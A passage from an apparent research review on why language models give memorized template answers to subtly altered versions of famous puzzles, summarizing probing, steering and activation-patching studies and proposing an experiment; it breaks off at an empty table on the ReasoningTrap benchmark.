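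Rules learned from past traffic can also fail when the traffic changes. The threshold set on the first 10% of a stream exceeded its error limit 18-fold when the prompts arrived sorted by class, because later prompts differed from the ones it had learned from. Surplus stayed within the limit on that stream because it kept collecting labels. But a limit on average errors doesn't protect against a rare kind of near miss. If a new kind makes up 0.5% of queries, a cache could answer all of them wrongly and still meet a 1% limit.

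Comparison also fails if the store lacks the right template. Famous puzzles are easy to collect, but a model may have memorized many other tasks that nobody thought to include. The stored text closest to the request may also differ from the one that misleads the model, as happened when o1 answered the altered sock puzzle.

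## Whether hidden states register the altered detail

A language model's hidden states almost certainly encode the altered detail of a near-miss request, since the detail is part of the text. It's much less clear whether they also encode that the request departs from its familiar template. No published study seems to have tested this on altered versions of well-known puzzles, and results for related failures are mixed. One direction in the hidden states separates impossible math and coding questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.939, but probes for factual errors that come from a familiar association reach an AUROC of at most 0.69.

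### A readable change and a represented mismatch

A probe trained to tell the chameleon puzzle with 13 purple chameleons from the version with 15 will probably succeed, because different numbers produce different hidden states. But this shows only a *readable change*. A *represented mismatch* would be a signal that the request differs from its template in a way that makes the template answer wrong. The number 15 can't be that signal by itself, since the original puzzle also has 15 yellow chameleons.

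Testing the probe on templates it has never seen helps show whether it detects alterations in general or only details of particular puzzles. A probe that has only learned to spot a number in the chameleon puzzle won't detect that a river crossing lacks a wolf. If a probe trained on chameleons, lockers and water jugs still separates the two versions of the river puzzle, the hidden states of altered puzzles must have something in common. But famous puzzles appear in training data in nearly fixed wording, so the probe may only have learned to recognize memorized text. It would then also flag a harmless rewording, such as a river crossing with a fox, a goose and corn, so the test needs to include such rewordings.

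Probes can also detect where the examples came from. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes this problem in research on types of reasoning, where the examples of each type usually come from a different benchmark. A probe can then reach high accuracy just by identifying the benchmark, though matched pairs largely avoid this.

Another risk is that the probe learns the task itself. *Reason to Rote* (2025) notes that a linear probe on an arithmetic task could reach 50% accuracy by memorizing which output digit goes with which input digits. The paper therefore also uses the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state and needs no training.

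High surprisal, meaning that a model rates the text as improbable, is weak evidence that the model represents a mismatch. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were writing them. Surprisal rose after the change in all 19 models, yet almost none of them reported that anything had happened. That test changed a model's own output rather than a request. In a request, an unimportant change, such as replacing the wolf with a fox, could raise surprisal as much as a change that matters.

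### Questions with no valid answer

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that break a formal rule. The cotangent of −540° is undefined, and the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` raises an error, but models sometimes answer 0 and True, respectively. Du and Hu paired each impossible question with an answerable one about the same operation, for 800 pairs in math and 800 in Python. Length predicted which question was impossible no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

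They then looked for a difference in the hidden state of the question's last token, before the model generated anything:

1. They split the questions in half. Using the answerable questions in the training half, they found the 100 directions along which the hidden states vary most.
2. They removed those directions from every hidden state, which leaves a remainder *R*(*x*) for each question *x*.
3. They subtracted the average remainder of the answerable questions, *μ*ₐ, from that of the impossible ones, *μ*ᵤ, and scaled the result to length 1: *d* = (*μ*ᵤ − *μ*ₐ) / ‖*μ*ᵤ − *μ*ₐ‖.
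4. They scored each question in the test half by the cosine between *R*(*x*) and *d*.

The removed directions mostly reflect topic, wording and format, which the two kinds of question share. Across both datasets and 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC averaged 0.939 and ranged from 0.841 to 0.993. Removing these directions adds only a little, as the same method averaged 0.907 on complete hidden states. In three of four comparisons, a linear classifier did at least as well on the complete states as on the remainders. Labels matter more, since the best of four methods that searched the remainders without labels reached only 0.675.

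Part of the signal may be a readable change. The table gives an earlier set of models' AUROC for five kinds of impossible question.

| Impossible question | Mistral-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of a divergent series | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Division by zero | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Inverse trig function outside its domain | 0.758 | 0.893 | 0.990 |
| Trig function at an undefined point | 0.792 | 0.746 | 0.852 |
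| Inverse of a singular matrix | 0.554 | 0.765 | 0.958 |

A probe could detect division by zero just by recognizing a zero after a division sign, but identifying a singular matrix requires comparing its rows or calculating its determinant. On singular matrices, the probe scores close to chance for Mistral-7B, while its score for Qwen-14B suggests that the model's hidden states contain the result of a check like this.

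The training and test halves also contain the same kinds of question, so the headline figure doesn't show that the direction works on new kinds. When a direction was fitted on one dataset and tested on the other, its score fell by 0.080 on average. Du and Hu take this drop as evidence against a single general signal for unanswerable questions, but a drop this small also means that most of the signal carries over. This isn't a clean test on new kinds of question either, because both datasets include division by zero and square roots of negative numbers.

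For near misses, the most important question is whether the signal is present when the model gets the answer wrong. The AUROC covers all impossible questions, and in the four models that Du and Hu examined most closely, nearly half of the replies acknowledged the problem. The direction might work only on those questions. A rough calculation rules this out for some models, because the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the questions where the model acknowledged the problem and those it answered anyway, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Qwen3-14B acknowledged the problem in 28 of 48 math questions, and its overall AUROC was 0.988. Even if the direction separated those 28 perfectly, it must have scored about 0.97 on the rest. The same calculation gives at least 0.78 for Mistral-7B. Both figures assume that these questions are typical of the full set.

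To explain the wrong answers, Du and Hu compared *d* with a direction linked to safety refusals, the average hidden state for 50 harmful requests minus that for 50 harmless ones. The two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.087. Du and Hu conclude that the models represent the impossibility but don't route it to the mechanism that makes them refuse. The low cosine is evidence against one possible route, but harmful requests have little in common with impossible ones. The models also acknowledged that many questions were impossible without using any standard refusal phrase, so some other route must exist. A direction based on whether the model acknowledged the problem was closer to *d*, with an average cosine of 0.40 in the better-checked tests.

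### Steering along the impossibility direction

Du and Hu also tested whether the direction affects the answers. They added *d* to the hidden states for answerable questions, which should make the model claim that there is no valid answer. They subtracted it for impossible questions where the model had acknowledged the problem, which should make it answer them. As a control, they did the same with random directions of equal strength. The table gives the share of responses that changed, in percentage points above the random control, at the best of four strengths.

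| Model | Added, math | Added, code | Subtracted, math | Subtracted, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 35 | 38 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 35 | 48 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 37 | 21 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 22 | 42 | 24 |

The direction clearly influences behavior, especially in code, though picking the best of four strengths somewhat exaggerates the effects. Too much strength can make the output unusable. At the highest strength, about nine in ten of Mistral-7B's math responses were nonsense.

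Neither change in the table is an improvement, however, because adding the direction to answerable questions creates false alarms and subtracting it from impossible ones removes correct warnings. The useful change would be to add the direction when the model wrongly answers an impossible question. In a coarser test of this on 16 models, wrong answers fell by an average of 13 points in math and 9 in code, but these figures aren't corrected for the effect of adding a random direction.

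The labels behind the steering table are also imperfect. Language models labeled the responses using a written rubric, and one of the two researchers reviewed only the uncertain cases. In one code test, a second check rejected 10 of the 37 responses that the first check had counted as changed, though the best result in that test stayed the same. The Qwen3-8B figures don't include corrections from a second check.

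Du and Hu limit their claims to questions that break a formal rule. When they used reading questions whose answer was missing from the passage, adding the direction changed responses only 4 to 24 percentage points more often than the control did. Near misses are even less like rule-breaking questions, because recognizing one requires comparing it with the familiar task. A model can recognize that 84 divided by zero is undefined without comparing it to 84 divided by 2. Most near-miss requests also have a valid answer. A "no valid answer" signal might respond to a request to measure 4 litres with 6-litre and 12-litre jugs, which is impossible, but there is no reason to expect it to respond to a river-crossing puzzle in which the farmer has only a goat.

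### Errors that come from a familiar association

The errors in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) are more like template answers. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago will correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago". If little more than the verb changes, so that the prompt asks where he was born, the same association can lead the model to answer "Chicago" again, which is wrong.

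Cheang and colleagues collected 12,293 factual completions from each of two models. For every wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the prompt's subject and measured how much the predicted next words changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association with the subject. This gave 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 others for Llama-3-8B. They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

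| Probe reads | Llama: association-driven | Llama: other errors | Mistral: association-driven | Mistral: other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. If this carries over to near misses, the model's hidden states could look the same when it confidently recalls the solution to the wolf puzzle, whether or not the request mentions a wolf. Fine-tuning had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that led to association-driven errors, it declined only 33% of new ones, compared with 82% when they trained and tested it on questions that led to errors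 not driven by association.

There are two reasons to expect better results on near misses. First, the sorting rule selects errors that depend on the subject about as strongly as correct answers do, so the rule itself produces some of the resemblance between them. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but they found a similar pattern when they disturbed other parts of the computation. Second, the model may not have stored Obama's birthplace, in which case its hidden states contain nothing that contradicts Chicago, whereas a near-miss request always includes the information needed to reject the template answer.

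The two studies also probed for different things, so their results don't conflict. Du and Hu's direction reflects a property of the question, while these probes test whether an answer is correct. Representing the mismatch involves both, because the model has to encode that the question doesn't fit the answer it is recalling.

### How much the output already reveals

Even a successful probe may reveal little that the model's output scores don't. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered yes to all 1,200 questions, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures the probe hadn't seen in training.

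Most of this apparent hidden knowledge was already in the *output margin*, the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". Invalid conclusions tended to get lower margins, but every margin was above zero, so the model always answered "YES". When Villuri and colleagues moved the cutoff from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In larger models, the probe had hardly any advantage over the margin.

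| Model | Output margin (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 |

A near-miss detector could use the same idea by prompting the model to say whether a puzzle differs from the well-known version and comparing the scores for yes and no, without reading hidden states. But Villuri and colleagues asked their models directly about validity, while a user who wants a puzzle solved doesn't ask whether it is the standard one. A clear margin for the correct answer would show that the model can find the difference when asked, but the model might still fail to represent it while solving the puzzle.

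Invalid conclusions can also sound wrong on their own. A probe still scored 0.817 without the premises, compared with 0.962 with them. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things. In those cases, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. A probe could likewise detect an altered puzzle from its odd phrasing.

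To rule out such clues, Villuri and colleagues built a second task about an ant that moves on a grid. Each false final position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone didn't show whether it was false. On paths of two or three steps, the smallest model's probe scored 0.704 and its margin scored 0.587. On longer paths, both were close to chance, which suggests that the method doesn't produce a signal when the model hasn't done the computation.

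The most relevant result for near misses comes from the 82 questions that Qwen3-4B got wrong. On these, a probe trained on other logical structures had an AUROC of 0.771, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.1 either way because there were so few questions. A model's hidden states do seem to retain some information about the right answer even when it answers incorrectly.

### Details that a network discards

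A network can also lose the detail completely. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) took images of handwritten digits and everyday objects and showed that, for almost any image, they could change the content that determines its class without changing the network's hidden activations. They call this problem *excessive invariance*. A probe cannot separate two inputs that produce identical activations.

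One cause they identify is cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. It measures how well a network predicts the right label, so once some features are enough for that, learning others barely lowers the loss. If a classifier can recognize the wolf puzzle from the farmer, the river and the boat, training does little to make it track the cargo.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) describes *invariance-based* adversarial examples, the image counterpart of near misses, in which the correct answer changes but the model's prediction doesn't. In the paper's experiment, training classifiers to withstand small, harmless changes made them more vulnerable to these examples. Training a language model to give the same answer to every rewording of a puzzle might similarly make it more likely to miss a change that alters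 the answer, though the experiment used only image classifiers.

The altered detail seems less likely to be lost completely in text. The changed word reaches the model as a separate token, and training to predict text favors keeping details that may be repeated later. In the earlier example of the boat with the higher weight limit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly stated the new limit of 300 kg but still proposed five crossings.

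With images, the detail can also be lost when the system turns the picture into vectors. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas-like logo with four stripes or a chicken with three legs. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17% on the altered ones. About 76% of their answers to the altered pictures fit the familiar version.

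Blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so in some pictures the models could then use the extra stripe or leg. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest that the familiar answer overrides a detail that is at least partly available to the models. They don't prove it, because the background and the name could also affect how the models represent the object.

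Other work on image models leaves both explanations open. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models give the same answer when an optical illusion changes, and it lists tangled visual representations and a bias toward familiar text among the likely causes. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that the language component may cause the errors even when the image representation is adequate.

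### An experiment on altered puzzles

Researchers could test directly whether hidden states represent the mismatch between an altered puzzle and the familiar one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues provide a starting set of 25 well-known puzzles with 149 altered versions. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) has suitable rules for writing new ones: the edit should be small, the same principle should solve both versions, the difficulty should stay about the same, and the altered version should have a single, different solution. Malek and colleagues' trivialized puzzles would work less well, because a probe could separate the versions by difficulty alone.

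The experiment would have five steps:

1. For each famous puzzle, prepare the familiar version, several near misses and several harmless rewordings.
2. Ask an open-weight model that often gives template answers to solve each one, and record its hidden state at the end of the request, before it starts to answer.
3. Train a probe to separate the near misses from the familiar and reworded versions, leaving out one puzzle at a time with all its versions. Choose the layer using only the training puzzles.
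4. For the puzzle left out, keep only the versions to which the model gave the template answer. These are errors for the near misses and correct answers for the rest.
5. Count how often a near miss gets a higher probe score than a familiar or reworded version of the same puzzle. Chance is 50%.

The fourth step matters most because it ensures that the model gives the same answer to both groups, so the probe has to detect a difference that doesn't appear in the answer. Without this step, the probe could score well by detecting the near misses that the model is about to answer correctly.

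The probe should also beat simpler methods, including a text-only classifier, the model's surprisal at the request, and the model's output margin on the direct question of whether the puzzle is the standard one. A stricter test would also exclude whole kinds of alteration from the training data, though Lee and Kang's results on images suggest that a linear probe may not transfer that far.

Twenty-five puzzles would probably be too few. If the probe ranked one pair from each puzzle and got 75% right, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points. With 100 puzzles, it would be about 8. Adding versions of the same puzzle would help less than adding new puzzles, because their results are likely to be similar.

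If a probe worked on unseen puzzles and beat the simpler methods, that would be good evidence that the model represents the mismatch. If it failed on unseen puzzles while another probe could still read the changed number or the missing wolf, the model more likely encodes the detail without connecting it to the template. A failure wouldn't rule out a represented mismatch, because the signal could be nonlinear, sit at a different token or appear only once the model starts working through the puzzle.

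A successful probe would not show whether the model uses the signal. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) addresses this kind of question with *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Steering would be more practical here. Researchers could add the probe's direction to the model's hidden states on near misses it got wrong, compare the result with adding random directions, and check how many familiar puzzles the model starts to get wrong under the same steering.

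## How a remembered answer overrides a detail the model has read

A language model can encode the altered detail and still give the template answer. Both the detail and the memory affect the score of each possible next word, and the memory may have the larger effect. The closest evidence comes from prompts that contradict a well-known fact. The small model GPT-2 followed such prompts 96% of the time, but a much larger model did so only about 70% of the time. Related studies examine forgotten values, failed fact recall and ordinary math errors. None of these studies used altered versions of famous puzzles, so their relevance to near misses depends on how similar the errors are.

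### Two sources for the next word

Ortu, Jin and colleagues tested this kind of conflict in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024). A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can answer "Google" from the prompt or "Apple" from memory. All 10,000 prompts used facts that the model completes correctly when nothing contradicts them.

Each layer of a language model updates the hidden state *x* by adding the outputs of two blocks:

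*x*ₗ = *x*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ.

The attention block *a* brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block *m* processes each token separately and supplies much of what the model has memorized. Because the outputs add up, researchers can estimate how much each block raises or lowers the scores of "Apple" and "Google". In GPT-2, the competition goes roughly as follows:

1. The word "iPhone" cues the stored fact. In the early layers, its hidden state already contains information that favors "Apple".
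2. The information that favors "Google" is initially in the hidden state of the word "Google" itself.
3. Attention carries information to the last token, where the model predicts the next word.
4. After the fifth layer, the scores of the two words move apart, and the word with the higher final score wins.

When "Apple" wins, it is mostly because the model lowers the score of "Google". Two of GPT-2's 144 attention heads account for about 70% of the total contribution against "Google", and both attend strongly to that word. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to it by five, the share of "Apple"-type answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B, the larger model, raised the share from 30% to 50%. If near misses work similarly, a model that attends strongly to the altered detail may be suppressing it rather than using it.

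Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings on both models. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that its heads were much less specialized. So in newer models the competition may be spread over many components, with no small set of heads to adjust.

### Copying a word or working out an answer

Models gave the remembered word instead of the one in the prompt more often when the two were similar in meaning, and larger models relied on memory more. For the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B gave the remembered word almost 45% of the time. These results don't establish why a small change such as 13 to 15 is easy to miss, because the altered word in these prompts is also the correct answer. The test therefore can't separate the effect of a similar detail from that of a similar answer. The two are distinct in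 the river puzzle, where the altered detail is the missing wolf and cabbage and the competing answers are one crossing and seven.

The prompts are also easier than near misses because the word "Redefine" signals a change and the model only has to copy the new word. A request about a farmer and a goat doesn't contain the words "one trip", so the model has to work out from the cargo that one trip is enough. GPT-2's 96% therefore probably overstates how often an altered detail would override a remembered answer.

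A detail can influence the scores without changing the model's answer. Suppose that the remembered puzzle adds 9 points to the score for "seven" and 2 to the score for "one", while the list of cargo adds 1 and 6. The totals are 10 and 8, so the model gives "seven" a probability of 88% if these are the only options. A probe might easily read the cargo from the hidden state, since the cargo strongly affects the scores. If the cargo added 9 points to "one" instead of 6, "one" would have the higher score. In a real model, the contributions aren't this separate, because later layers process what earlier ones have added.

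The remembered answer and the changed detail compete again at every word of the reply. The one-trip and seven-trip answers both start with the farmer taking the goat across. In the seven-trip answer, he then returns alone. If the model writes that step, its reply resembles the wolf puzzle more closely than the request did, which may make the next step of the old solution more likely. This could explain why ChatGPT included a cabbage in its plan for a man and a goat.

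### A value that is present but not reported

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler error, in which a model fails to repeat a value from its prompt. In one task, the prompt might set KEY1 to "apple", add filler text, set KEY2 to "banana", add more filler and then ask for KEY1. A second task assigned several values to the same key and asked for the first. Models often gave a more recent value.

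The researchers took the trials in which Qwen2.5-3B answered with the wrong value and trained a linear probe to predict the right one. There were about 50 possible values, so random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model right, all trials (%) | Probe right on wrong-value trials, middle layer (%) | Probe right on wrong-value trials, last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
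| Two keys | 256 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 73.9 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 39.0 |
| First value of one key | 256 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 35.4 |
| First value of one key | 512 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 |

The paper's headline accuracy of 0.739 is the best of the four results, though even the lowest is well above chance. But the model computes its word scores almost linearly from the last hidden state, so the last-layer probe, like Villuri and colleagues' output margin, may show only that the right value was a close runner-up.

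To locate the failure, Karim and colleagues used activation patching, copying activations from successful runs into failed ones. Late attention blocks tended to restore the right value, while late MLP blocks pushed the model away from it. Restating the correct value every 128 tokens had a much larger effect, raising Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 on the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens. The paper describes control tests with sham or wrong restatements but doesn't report their results.

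The method may help less with near misses than with these tasks, where the right value is far from the question and the competing value is closer. A famous puzzle is short, and the competing answer comes from training, so distance is unlikely to be the main problem. Restating the boat's new weight limit in its reply didn't help Claude 3.5 Sonnet either.

### How much support the right answer lacks

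A model may also detect a problem without the signal reaching the part that chooses words. Ruscio and Thompson argued in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations* (March 2026) that models reliably identify uncertain inputs but that this signal is only "weakly coupled to the output layer". That would have directly supported the idea that a model can recognize a mismatch and still give the template answer.

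The October revision, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), no longer makes this argument. The original code normalized the final hidden state twice, which distorted every measurement of the output. For Qwen2.5-3B, the word ranked first in the distorted state matched the model's actual first choice only 16% of the time. The original version claimed that strengthening the right answer almost never changed this model's choice. In the revised experiment, strengthening it changed the choice in 90.7% of failures, though the prompts and questions were also different.

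The revision uses short factual questions to test whether the first word of the right answer can be read from a model's middle layers. The word has to score higher than decoys of the same type, such as other cities. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a trained probe could read it in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels. The right answer is therefore readable in some failures, but only a minority.

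What decides the first word is the *selection margin*:

margin = score of the right word − score of its strongest competitor.

Ruscio and Thompson raised the support for the right word to the level typical of the model's correct answers. This made the right word the model's first choice in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for a random change of the same size. Adjusting only the competing word's support worked in 3% to 8% of failures. If near misses are similar, weakening the template answer may not be enough without also strengthening the right one.

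Even with the right first word, the full answer was correct in only 30% to 38% of the failures. The method requires the researcher to know the answer, so it isn't a way to correct a model in use. In pairs of failures with similar starting margins, those with a readable answer recovered less often in all eight models, at least when the researchers used the model's own output layer to decide what was readable. A successful near-miss probe therefore wouldn't mean that the error was easy to fix.

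Another of their experiments is closer to a near miss. They took questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format but not with another, and copied the hidden state from the successful version into the failed one at the start of the late layers. The right word became the model's first choice in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. A researcher could run a similar test on Malek and colleagues' rewritten puzzles by copying hidden states from the football version into a failed run on the altered chameleon puzzle and checking whether the answer improves. But a failed transfer would be hard to interpret, because the two texts differ much more than two prompt formats do.

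### Common tasks and common words

A template may be hard to override partly because the model has seen that task so often. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made a broader version of this argument in *Embers of Autoregression*. They found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable, even though the decoding steps were the same.

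Their 2024 follow-up tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it still did better on more probable tasks and texts, and used fewer reasoning tokens on them. The acronym task is essentially a near miss, since one word in the instruction changes the answer. A lower score on the rare version doesn't prove that the model gave the template answer, though, because it could have made a spelling mistake rather than used the first letters.

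Ruscio and Thompson found that the models' scores, averaged over many prompts, favored the wrong word over the right one in 67% to 82% of failures. These average scores were higher for common words. But removing the hidden-state direction associated with frequency recovered the right word in only 2% to 5% of failures, so a general preference for common words is not the main obstacle in those questions. Task frequency could still have an effect, because a famous solution can be common even if its individual words are not.

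### An error signal that doesn't repair the error

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's written solution to a math problem would be wrong. The errors were ordinary ones on a standard benchmark, not template answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, although the model's stated confidence was almost as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5 on average) as for correct ones (4.87).

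The researchers then tried to use this signal to improve the answers. The table gives accuracy before and after some of these attempts. The first four rows and the last two use different sets of problems.

| Attempted repair | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the error direction, moderate strength | 53 to 56 | 60 to 60 |
| Remove the error direction, highest strength | 53 to 47 | 60 to 64 |
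| Retry every problem | 60 to 57 | 70 to 67 |
| Use the probe to pick one of 12 solutions, instead of picking at random | 56 to 62 | 72 to 70 |
| Blend in hidden states from a correct solution, half strength | 65 to 0 | 33 to 7 |
| Subtract the error direction, half strength | 65 to 65 | 33 to 47 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects errors but doesn't help cause them. The last row partly contradicts their claim that every intervention failed. However, the 7B model's scores in that test are all consistent with a set of only 15 problems. If the set was that small, the rise from 33% to 47% is only two more correct answers.

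Another possible explanation for some of the failures is that the probe mostly detects which problems are hard. To pick the best of 12 solutions, the signal only has to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones; it doesn't have to cause anything. Yet the probe scored far lower than majority vote, which reached 75% with both models. When Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, the 3B model's probe scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95.

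The blending result is also weak evidence about causation. The experiment inserted hidden states from one piece of writing into another, and the output became incoherent, so the edit may just have disrupted the model. Ruscio and Thompson's transfers worked much better, perhaps because they used the same question and the same position in the text.

Most of the interventions that do change behavior have a more specific target. Ortu and colleagues changed the balance between two known words, and Du and Hu's steering made models more or less likely to treat a question as impossible. A general error direction may contain no information about the right answer, in which case removing it can't supply the solution to a hard math problem if the model doesn't have it. Near misses might be easier to repair. The correct answer is often simple once the model stops following the template, so a signal that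 only weakens recall could be enough.

### Training that strengthens recall

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check. Qwen2.5-Math improved on several math benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, attribute much of this gain to memorized answers. The model had probably seen some benchmark questions before, and the training made it more likely to retrieve their answers. Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorized the questions, didn't develop the same pattern.

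Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval to a trigger in layers 18 to 20 of the 7-billion-parameter model. When they restored the MLP weights in those layers to their values before the training, accuracy on the supposedly leaked questions from one benchmark fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on a benchmark without known leaks stayed at 70%. This supports the idea that the layers help retrieve particular answers, though most of the leaked questions didn't depend on them.

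The labels are imperfect, however, because the researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. Better formatting or luck could also produce that change. They report that the original model already got 78% of the leaked questions right, which is hard to reconcile with that rule.

They also built a version that intervenes only when a probe detects likely memorization. For 79 of 128 supposedly leaked questions, it halved the activity of selected neurons, and accuracy on the full 128 fell from 100% to 85%. Accuracy hardly changed on newer benchmarks, mainly because the probe almost never triggered the intervention there. The starting accuracy of 100% reflects how the researchers chose the questions, so any disturbance could only lower it.

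The memorized answer was correct in these tests, but in a near miss it is wrong. A direct test would change one number in each leaked question so that the memorized answer is no longer correct. If the explanation is right, the training should make the model give that answer more often, and restoring layers 18 to 20 should reduce those errors. A drop in accuracy alone wouldn't confirm the explanation, since the training might also have damaged other abilities.

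Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, proposes a method that could in principle work without knowing the right answer. A probe estimates how strongly the model is relying on memory, as a score *m* between 0 and 1. The system then adds a steering vector *v* to the hidden state *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + *αm* × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *α* sets the maximum strength. The vector points from the average hidden state on memorized material to the average on problems that require new reasoning. Zhang reports better logical consistency and factual accuracy, but the tests didn't use altered templates.

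The probe's training examples are a problem for that use. The memorization examples include famous quotations and trivia, while the reasoning examples include complex math problems, so the probe may only detect the type of text. An altered riddle has familiar wording, like the memorization examples, but needs fresh reasoning. The probe might also respond just as strongly to the original riddle, where the remembered answer is right. Steering the model away from memory would then make it get the original wrong.

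## Whether longer reasoning catches the difference

Writing out its reasoning first might make a model less likely to repeat a remembered answer, because it has more room to notice an altered detail, but it also has more room to explain that detail away. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on altered problems with and without extended reasoning, and all four did worse with it. But some of the drops were tiny, and several of the test's sample math problems have faulty answers. The models are also old, and no published study seems to have repeated the comparison on altered puzzles with the models of late 2026.

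### Restating the problem

A model that starts by writing "the farmer has only a goat" can refer back to that condition at every later step. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found an effect like this with a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Without instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this wrong in all 20 trials. When told to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action, it was right in 17 of 20. But in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions worked in all 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in at most 6 of 20 when they were part of a long production prompt.

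Longer reasoning also gives a model time to correct itself. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from reasoning errors two to three times as often as standard models on some tasks that benefit from step-by-step computation. But on LogiQA2, a logic test, the standard models recovered more often and scored higher.

A wrong restatement at the start, such as calling the request the classic river puzzle, can mislead every later step. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that the first few tokens of a response can commit a model to a style of reasoning. On arithmetic with changed rules, models mostly worked without backtracking. Making them start with a word such as "Okay", which encourages backtracking, improved performance by up to 60%.

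Earlier reasoning can lower accuracy on a later problem even when the two are unrelated. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated math problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. Accuracy fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and every open-weight model they tested, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 largely kept their accuracy.

### The ReasoningTrap test

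Jang and colleagues' test set, ReasoningTrap, contains 84 altered math problems and 80 altered puzzles. The math problems are adapted from AIME, an American high-school competition, and MATH500, a standard set of competition-style problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote five altered versions of each of 220 originals. o4-mini then filtered out versions that were invalid, unsolvable or too close to the original, and a person with mathematical expertise checked the rest, leaving 84 of the 1,100 versions.

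The puzzles are trivial variants of well-known ones and cover ten puzzle ideas. One asks how to measure 3 gallons with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons. The answer is to fill the 3-gallon jug.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both settings, so the models still wrote out a solution with reasoning off, though a shorter one.

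| Model | AIME, off | AIME, on | MATH500, off | MATH500, on | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
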